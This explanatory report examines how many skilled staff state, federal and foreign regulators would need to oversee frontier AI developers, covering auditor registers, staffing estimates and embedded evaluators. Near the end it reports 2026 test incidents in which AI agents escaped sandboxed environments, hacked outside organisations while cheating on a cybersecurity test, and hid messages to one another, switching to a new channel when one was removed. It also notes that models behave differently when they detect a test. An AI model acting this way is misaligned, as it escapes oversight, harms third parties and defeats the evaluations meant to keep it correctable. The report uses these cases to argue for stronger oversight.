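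From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 allows only auditors on a state register to audit the internal controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes registration fees, a channel for reporting misconduct, and the agency's power to investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the Attorney General.

An auditor may not seek or accept a job with a developer while auditing it. An earlier version of the law would have continued this ban for 12 months after the audit, and the federal rule for chemical sites, due to take effect in 2027, continues a similar ban for two years. Under the final version, an auditor could start discussing a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends, unless another of the law's independence rules prevented it.

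Neither law gives the state much information about the developers. The auditor gives its report to the developer. The yearly reports that verification organizations send to the agency and the legislature cover their methods, governance and funding, but not their findings. Even if a good auditor examined a developer every year, state officials could remain unaware of the problems it found, such as a safety committee that met too late.

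The agency will still need experts to judge the auditors. In August 2025 it estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That is about two to three and a half times the amount proposed to carry out SB 53. Fees could cover the cost if enough auditors register. With 200 auditors, the average fee would be $25,000 to $50,000. A large accounting firm could easily pay that, but a university laboratory probably could not.

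The California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) lists no money for either law in its section on the agency, because the legislature passed the budget before it finished the two bills. If the money comes in the next annual budget, which starts in July 2027, the agency will have six months to write the criteria for SB 813.

The software industry group BSA (2025) opposed the auditor register partly because AI auditing is immature. The California Chamber of Commerce and others added that there were too few qualified auditors and no accepted standards. The legislature moved the start of the register from 2027 to 2029, which gives the profession time to develop. But registration will still not show whether an auditor's judgement is sound, only its identity and claimed credentials.

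Legislators considered building more of that skill inside the state. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created an AI Standards and Safety Commission to write standards for complying with California law and separate standards for companies that go well beyond it, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law dropped the commission. A proposed ballot measure would go further by creating a seven-member commission with power to regulate frontier AI companies. Its members would need expertise in a field such as AI safety or corporate governance, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

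### New York's new office

New York has put its oversight in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act creates a new office in the department and lets it write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

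Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). Every three months, they must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Eight large developers would send 32 summaries a year, which one specialist could read closely. All frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the department.

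The office may do more than file these documents. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, Hochul's announcement of the law said the office would evaluate whether developers comply with their safety protocols and publish a report every year. The office can find late or inconsistent summaries by reading them, but checking the committee in the earlier example would require its minutes and interviews with its members.

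The department is better suited to this work than an emergency office in one respect, because it already enforces a cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, and bank supervision involves judging how managers control risk. An examiner from that background would know how to ask who can overrule a risk committee, but would need help to judge whether the committee had seen the right tests of a model's ability to write malicious code.

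The office had no name yet when the law firm Davis Polk described it, and the number and skills of its staff are still unclear. The department funds its existing supervision largely by charging the companies it oversees. If an AI office of ten people cost $3 million a year, eight large developers would each pay an average of $375,000 under the same method. That is a trivial amount for such companies, and this funding would protect the office from cuts to the state's general budget.

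New York's office will also enforce some provisions against large developers, according to Davis Polk. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $300 million. New York's office will therefore have to rely more on persuasion and publicity, and a critical annual report will have influence only if outsiders believe that the office's staff understand what they are criticising.

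### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's law goes further than California's because it will require large developers to be audited. The audits will be yearly, while OSHA requires them at chemical sites only every three years. But a developer that releases four models a year will have made most of its decisions about them before the audit, so the audit can mainly improve later models.

The state will need auditors in 2028, a year before California's register opens. It could use the verification organizations that California designates, if California's agency meets its January 2028 deadline and approves some quickly. Otherwise, the first audits will depend on a profession that California's industry groups considered unready in 2025.

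The false pollution reports in Gujarat showed that compulsory audits do not remove the need for skilled officials. Illinois will need officials who can recognise when an auditor has praised a company's procedures without checking that anyone follows them. As in New York, it is not yet clear how many the state will have.

### Help from outside the state

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them. It works with developers through voluntary agreements and has no power to regulate them. Its published work could help a state judge whether a developer's own tests were too easy, but it would not help much in judging whether managers acted on the results, because the center evaluates models and not companies' management.

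California can send incident reports to the federal government, the governor, the legislature and "appropriate" state agencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. The list does not mention other states, so a New York official might have to ask the developer for a report that California already holds. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so university researchers cannot get them through a records request.

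Universities can still contribute in other ways. California relied on academics for the 2025 expert report behind SB 53, and under SB 813 a university can become a designated auditor. Writing a report takes a few months, but supervision is ongoing. A professor who works for a state ten days a year can review its questions for developers but does not have time to follow up on the answers.

Outside auditors can offer more time, though developers usually pay them. A state could instead hire an auditor to examine one developer's decisions. At an illustrative $300 an hour, a 500-hour examination would cost $150,000, so the entire $618,000 proposed for the Office of Emergency Services would pay for about four a year.

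### Federal and state expertise

Supporters of a single federal body point out that there are only a few frontier developers, and that they offer the same models in every state. If a competent team needs two people in each of five specialities, such as cybersecurity, biology, model testing, security of the developer's own systems and management auditing, one national team needs ten people. If California, New York and Illinois each build a team, they need 30, and they will compete with one another, the federal government and the developers to hire them. A federal team could also use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that state officials normally cannot see.

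This argument is strong for technical testing but weaker for management, where auditing skills matter more and states have some experience. By 2008, state and local agencies had inspected a much larger share of their chemical sites than the EPA had of its own. But those agencies had more staff per site, and their inspectors did not have to understand models that change every few months.

Supporters of state laws mainly reply that the federal body does not exist. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said Washington was "unable or unwilling" to take the lead on assessing AI's risks (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (2026)). He was promoting his own law, which does not require anyone to assess a developer. Still, a small state office can collect documents and incident reports that a federal regulator could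 use later.

States could avoid some of the duplication by sharing a team of specialists. New York's amendments brought some of its main definitions closer to California's, so one team could assess a developer for both. The states would have to agree on who pays, let one another see confidential documents, and accept findings by people they do not employ. Because their laws are new, they could still arrange this before each has hired its own staff.

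The federal government may try to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that announced a national policy of "minimally burdensome" AI regulation, and Mondaq warned that the RAISE Act might face federal opposition as a result. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding one would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. The federal government can also put pressure on states by attaching conditions to federal funding.

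The order did not stop the states from legislating. New York finished its amendments three months later, and California enacted its two audit laws in September 2026. But the threat to state laws may make recruitment harder. An engineer who leaves an AI company for New York's new office would take a large pay cut for a job that Congress or a court could make pointless.

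## How many people oversight of AI developers would take

Suppose a regulator oversees 12 frontier developers, which together release 25 models a year. It spends 150 inspector-days a year on each developer, the top of the range that the Chemical Safety Board gave for a British refinery. It also spends 300 hours assessing each model report, the upper end of the range for a typical new offshore safety case in Britain. These figures are illustrative.

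| Work | Calculation | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting developers | 12 × 150 | 1,800 |
| Assessing model reports | 25 × 300 hours ÷ 7.5 hours a day | 1,000 |
| Total | | 2,800 |

The regulator needs 17.5 people if each has 160 days a year for this work, or 21 if each has the 1,000 field hours a year used for chemical inspectors in earlier examples. Other inputs change the answer much more.

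| Change to the inputs | People needed |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5 |
| 8 developers at 80 days each, 15 reports at 100 hours each | 5 |
| 50 reports a year | 24 |
| 300 days for each developer | 29 |
| 300 days for each developer, 50 reports at 600 hours each | 48 |
| Six people working full-time at each developer | 78 |

The number of reports could double even without any new models, because Europe's code normally requires developers to update reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The six people in the last row match the size of the team that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has placed at Anthropic.

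The least certain input is the 150 days per developer. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months. At 20 working days a month, that is 480 person-days, more than three times the assumed figure. The pilot covers only the risk that models might secretly work against their developer, but Apollo will run new experiments, which take longer than checking whether managers followed a procedure. A regulator with 150 days could examine a developer's management and sample its test results, but it could not do research on that scale.

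### Adding tests, incidents and legal work

A regulator that only reads developers' test results has to trust that the tests were hard enough. To run its own tests, it needs engineers and computing power. It also needs people to investigate incidents and lawyers to defend its decisions. The next table adds these tasks to the first estimate, again using illustrative assumptions.

| Work | Assumption | People needed |
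|---|---|---|
| Inspections and model reports | As above | 17.5 |
| Running tests | 25 models, four people for 30 days each | 18.75 |
| Incident response | 40 incidents, 15 days each | 3.75 |
| Legal work | Fixed team | 6 |
| Management, security and support | One person for every five others | 9.2 |
| Total | | About 55 |

Forty incidents a year may be far too low an estimate. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That count is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, but if all 12 developers had 80 incidents a year and each took 15 days to investigate, incident response alone would need 90 people. A regulator would have to choose which incidents to investigate, and could miss the most important one by choosing poorly.

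The estimate should include security staff because the regulator would hold secrets that thieves and foreign governments want. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

With six people working full-time at each developer, the total rises from 55 to about 128.

### Comparison with present staff

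The European AI Office's two enforcement units had 72 people in July 2026, more than the estimate of 55, but they also have many other duties. California's two offices would have ten posts between them under the 2026–27 budget proposal, fewer than even the first 17.5.

Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest to having the technical staff that oversight would take. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has roughly 100 employees. That figure probably counts only technical staff, since the institute had about 250 people in total in August 2025.

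Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and its American equivalent's at $10 million. At the $282,000 per post that California budgeted, $10 million would pay for about 35 people, with nothing left for computing. In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

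These numbers are small by the standards of chemical safety. With the 2,800 days in the first estimate, OSHA could make 210 inspections of 100 hours each, enough to inspect each of its 8,970 PSM sites once every 43 years. An AI regulator could use the same days to inspect every developer every year and read every model report. At California's cost per post, the fuller team of 55 would cost $15.6 million a year, or $1.3 million per developer. A government could raise that with a modest levy, so the number of posts is a smaller obstacle than finding people with the right skills, paying them enough and getting them access to the evidence.

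### Pay and recruitment

Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year, far more than the AI Office offers. Paying $1 million each to the 40 people who inspect, test and investigate in the estimate would cost $40 million a year. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluations, an average of at least $200 million a year. A government could also afford $40 million, but most public pay scales do not allow such salaries.

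Britain's AI Security Institute recruits partly by offering influence. Its summer 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, promises "direct lines" to the prime minister's office and work with the leading developers. The institute's staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star.

The institute also changed how it hires. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates fair and open competition for British government jobs, approved exceptions to the usual recruitment process and publishes those for senior posts. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) quotes the institute's chief technology adviser, Jade Leung, who says the exceptions let it compete for "highly technical, globally sought-after talent". The Commission has since extended the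 approach to other organisations. Leung and the Commission both had reason to present the scheme as a success, but the institute's size supports their account.

Another British government unit had the money to hire but could not fill all its posts. Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for the civil service, had 46 staff in June 2025 instead of the promised 70. The unit spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the previous financial year, and its department blamed slow recruitment for the underspend. It spent £3.7 million on salaries, or about £80,000 per person if it had 46 staff all year. That is roughly a tenth of what the best-paid technical staff at AI companies earn.

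Regulators must also compete with nonprofit evaluators for staff. In August 2026 METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months, seven times the American agency's annual budget. Nonprofits can offer public-interest work without a government pay scale or, in the European case, a citizenship requirement. Some of the people they train may later join a regulator, but in the short run their hiring leaves fewer evaluators for the government.

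### Where the comparison with chemical plants fails

A refinery unit can run for decades, so an inspector's knowledge of it lasts, but an AI developer may replace a model within months. One person would need eight weeks for a 300-hour assessment, which is half the life of a model that the company replaces after four months. Three people could finish in under three weeks, but if they received the report only at release, they would still finish after the release. The developer's way of approving models changes less often, so a fault found there is still worth correcting after the company has replaced the model. This is a good reason to spend more days inspecting companies than reading reports, as the first estimate does.

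AI inspectors also have few settled standards. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that there were not yet any standards even for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it. Testing a model is also less reliable than measuring the thickness of a corroded pipe, because some models behave differently when they detect a test.

Much of the evidence exists only inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and staff interviews. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

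Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious argument, since publishing the evidence could increase the risk that METR was assessing. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence could examine it without publishing it, but outsiders would have to trust the regulator's judgement, so its staff would need to be especially competent.

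### What an inspector could have asked about the 2026 test incidents

Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests in environments meant to have no internet connection, but its models got online and broke into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

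A faulty network setting is a technical mistake, but a safety management system should catch it before a dangerous test begins. An inspector could have asked each company for:

- the record of who checked that the environment had no route to the internet, and how
- any later change to the environment, with its review
- the name of the person who could stop a test, and how quickly that person would learn of a problem
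- evidence that staff had checked the other test environments after the first escape

An experienced auditor who doesn't know how to train a model could make all of these requests, with help from a network security engineer to judge the answers.

OpenAI's case also raises a question about how the company responds to warnings. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, agents in the test left messages for one another in an internal database. Researchers removed that channel, but the agents reportedly found another before one tried to hack an outside company. An inspector would want to know who decided to continue the test after the first discovery, and whether anyone considered that the agents might find another channel. Chevron made a similar mistake in 2006 when it replaced only part of a pipe.

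Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Apollo does this kind of work, so it benefits if others agree, but the incidents support its point.

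### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

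In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The terms differ considerably.

| Evaluator | Team or duration | Access | Publication |
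|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No prior approval, limited redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with confidential details redacted on request |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Results on released models only |

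The first row is based on CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls the pilot a first step and says it is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI decides on each request for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The most important restriction for judging management is on conversations with employees. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety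 research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages.

OSHA's inspectors rely on interviews with workers to find out which procedures staff ignore. An OpenAI employee who thinks a manager overruled a safety team has little reason to say so through a channel the company supervises. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

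### Resident inspectors and the danger of closeness

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for this arrangement, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors work at the reactor sites they oversee.

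Both kinds of officials report to an agency with power over the company. The Commission trains, certifies and pays its resident inspectors, and a plant operator that dislikes an inspector's findings can't end the inspections. AI developers, by contrast, invite their evaluators, negotiate their access and can decline to renew the arrangement. OpenAI also reviews and approves each member of Transluce's team.

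Size is another difference. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined process. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell has a commercial interest in more auditing because his company works in AI security. Still, six people working 160 days each would have 960 days a year, more than six times the 150 in the first estimate, so they could examine a few subjects well.

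Working inside a company can weaken an inspector's judgement. Inspectors who spend years among the same engineers may come to like them, depend on them for explanations and see their habits as normal. Evaluators at AI companies face the same pressures, and also depend on the company for future work. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, so Transluce will be negotiating new terms around the time it reports on the first pilot. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which removes one incentive to be lenient.

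Other business ties are harder to dismiss. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

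Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce the risk of their growing too close to the companies they evaluate, but it would require more staff. If evaluators need three months to learn a company's systems and move on after two years, they spend an eighth of their time learning. A national team of 72 evaluators, six at each of 12 developers, would need to grow to about 82 to do the same work. Developers may resist rotation because evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks about barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Such a rule would still allow evaluators to move later, perhaps after a break, but it would stop a scarce specialist from serving several companies in the same year.

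### Proposals for public expertise

Amodei has also asked for laws. In June 2026 he proposed compulsory testing by qualified outside organisations in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could speed up the other risks (summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*). Under this proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model, much as the FAA can ground an aircraft. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a broader law that would include embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

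The aviation model depends on an agency that can recognise a bad test report. The FAA had the power to refuse the 737 MAX but knew too little about its new software to use that power well. An AI agency that relied entirely on outside testers could end up in the same position. Amodei runs a company that the law would cover, and a large developer could meet such requirements more easily than a small one.

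Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims, an approach that resembles the British safety case. This would help a small regulator, because staff could concentrate on the most important claims instead of reading everything. But the developer would write the claims, so they would omit any hazard it had not thought of. Apollo also warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

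Mint's article recommends that Washington follow the example of Britain's institute. Doing so would give the United States skilled testers, but the institute relies on developers' cooperation, and its model does not settle who would act on a bad result. Critics of the voluntary approach told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that without legislation and agreed standards the companies could dictate how outsiders examine them.

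A law could give the regulator the embedded evaluators' unredacted reports, which would let it use their work at little public cost. Transluce's full findings currently go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the evaluators at each of 12 developers produced four reports a year and an official spent 80 hours reading each report, the reading would take 3,840 hours a year, or about three people. They would need enough experience of both AI and auditing to notice what an evaluator had failed to ask.
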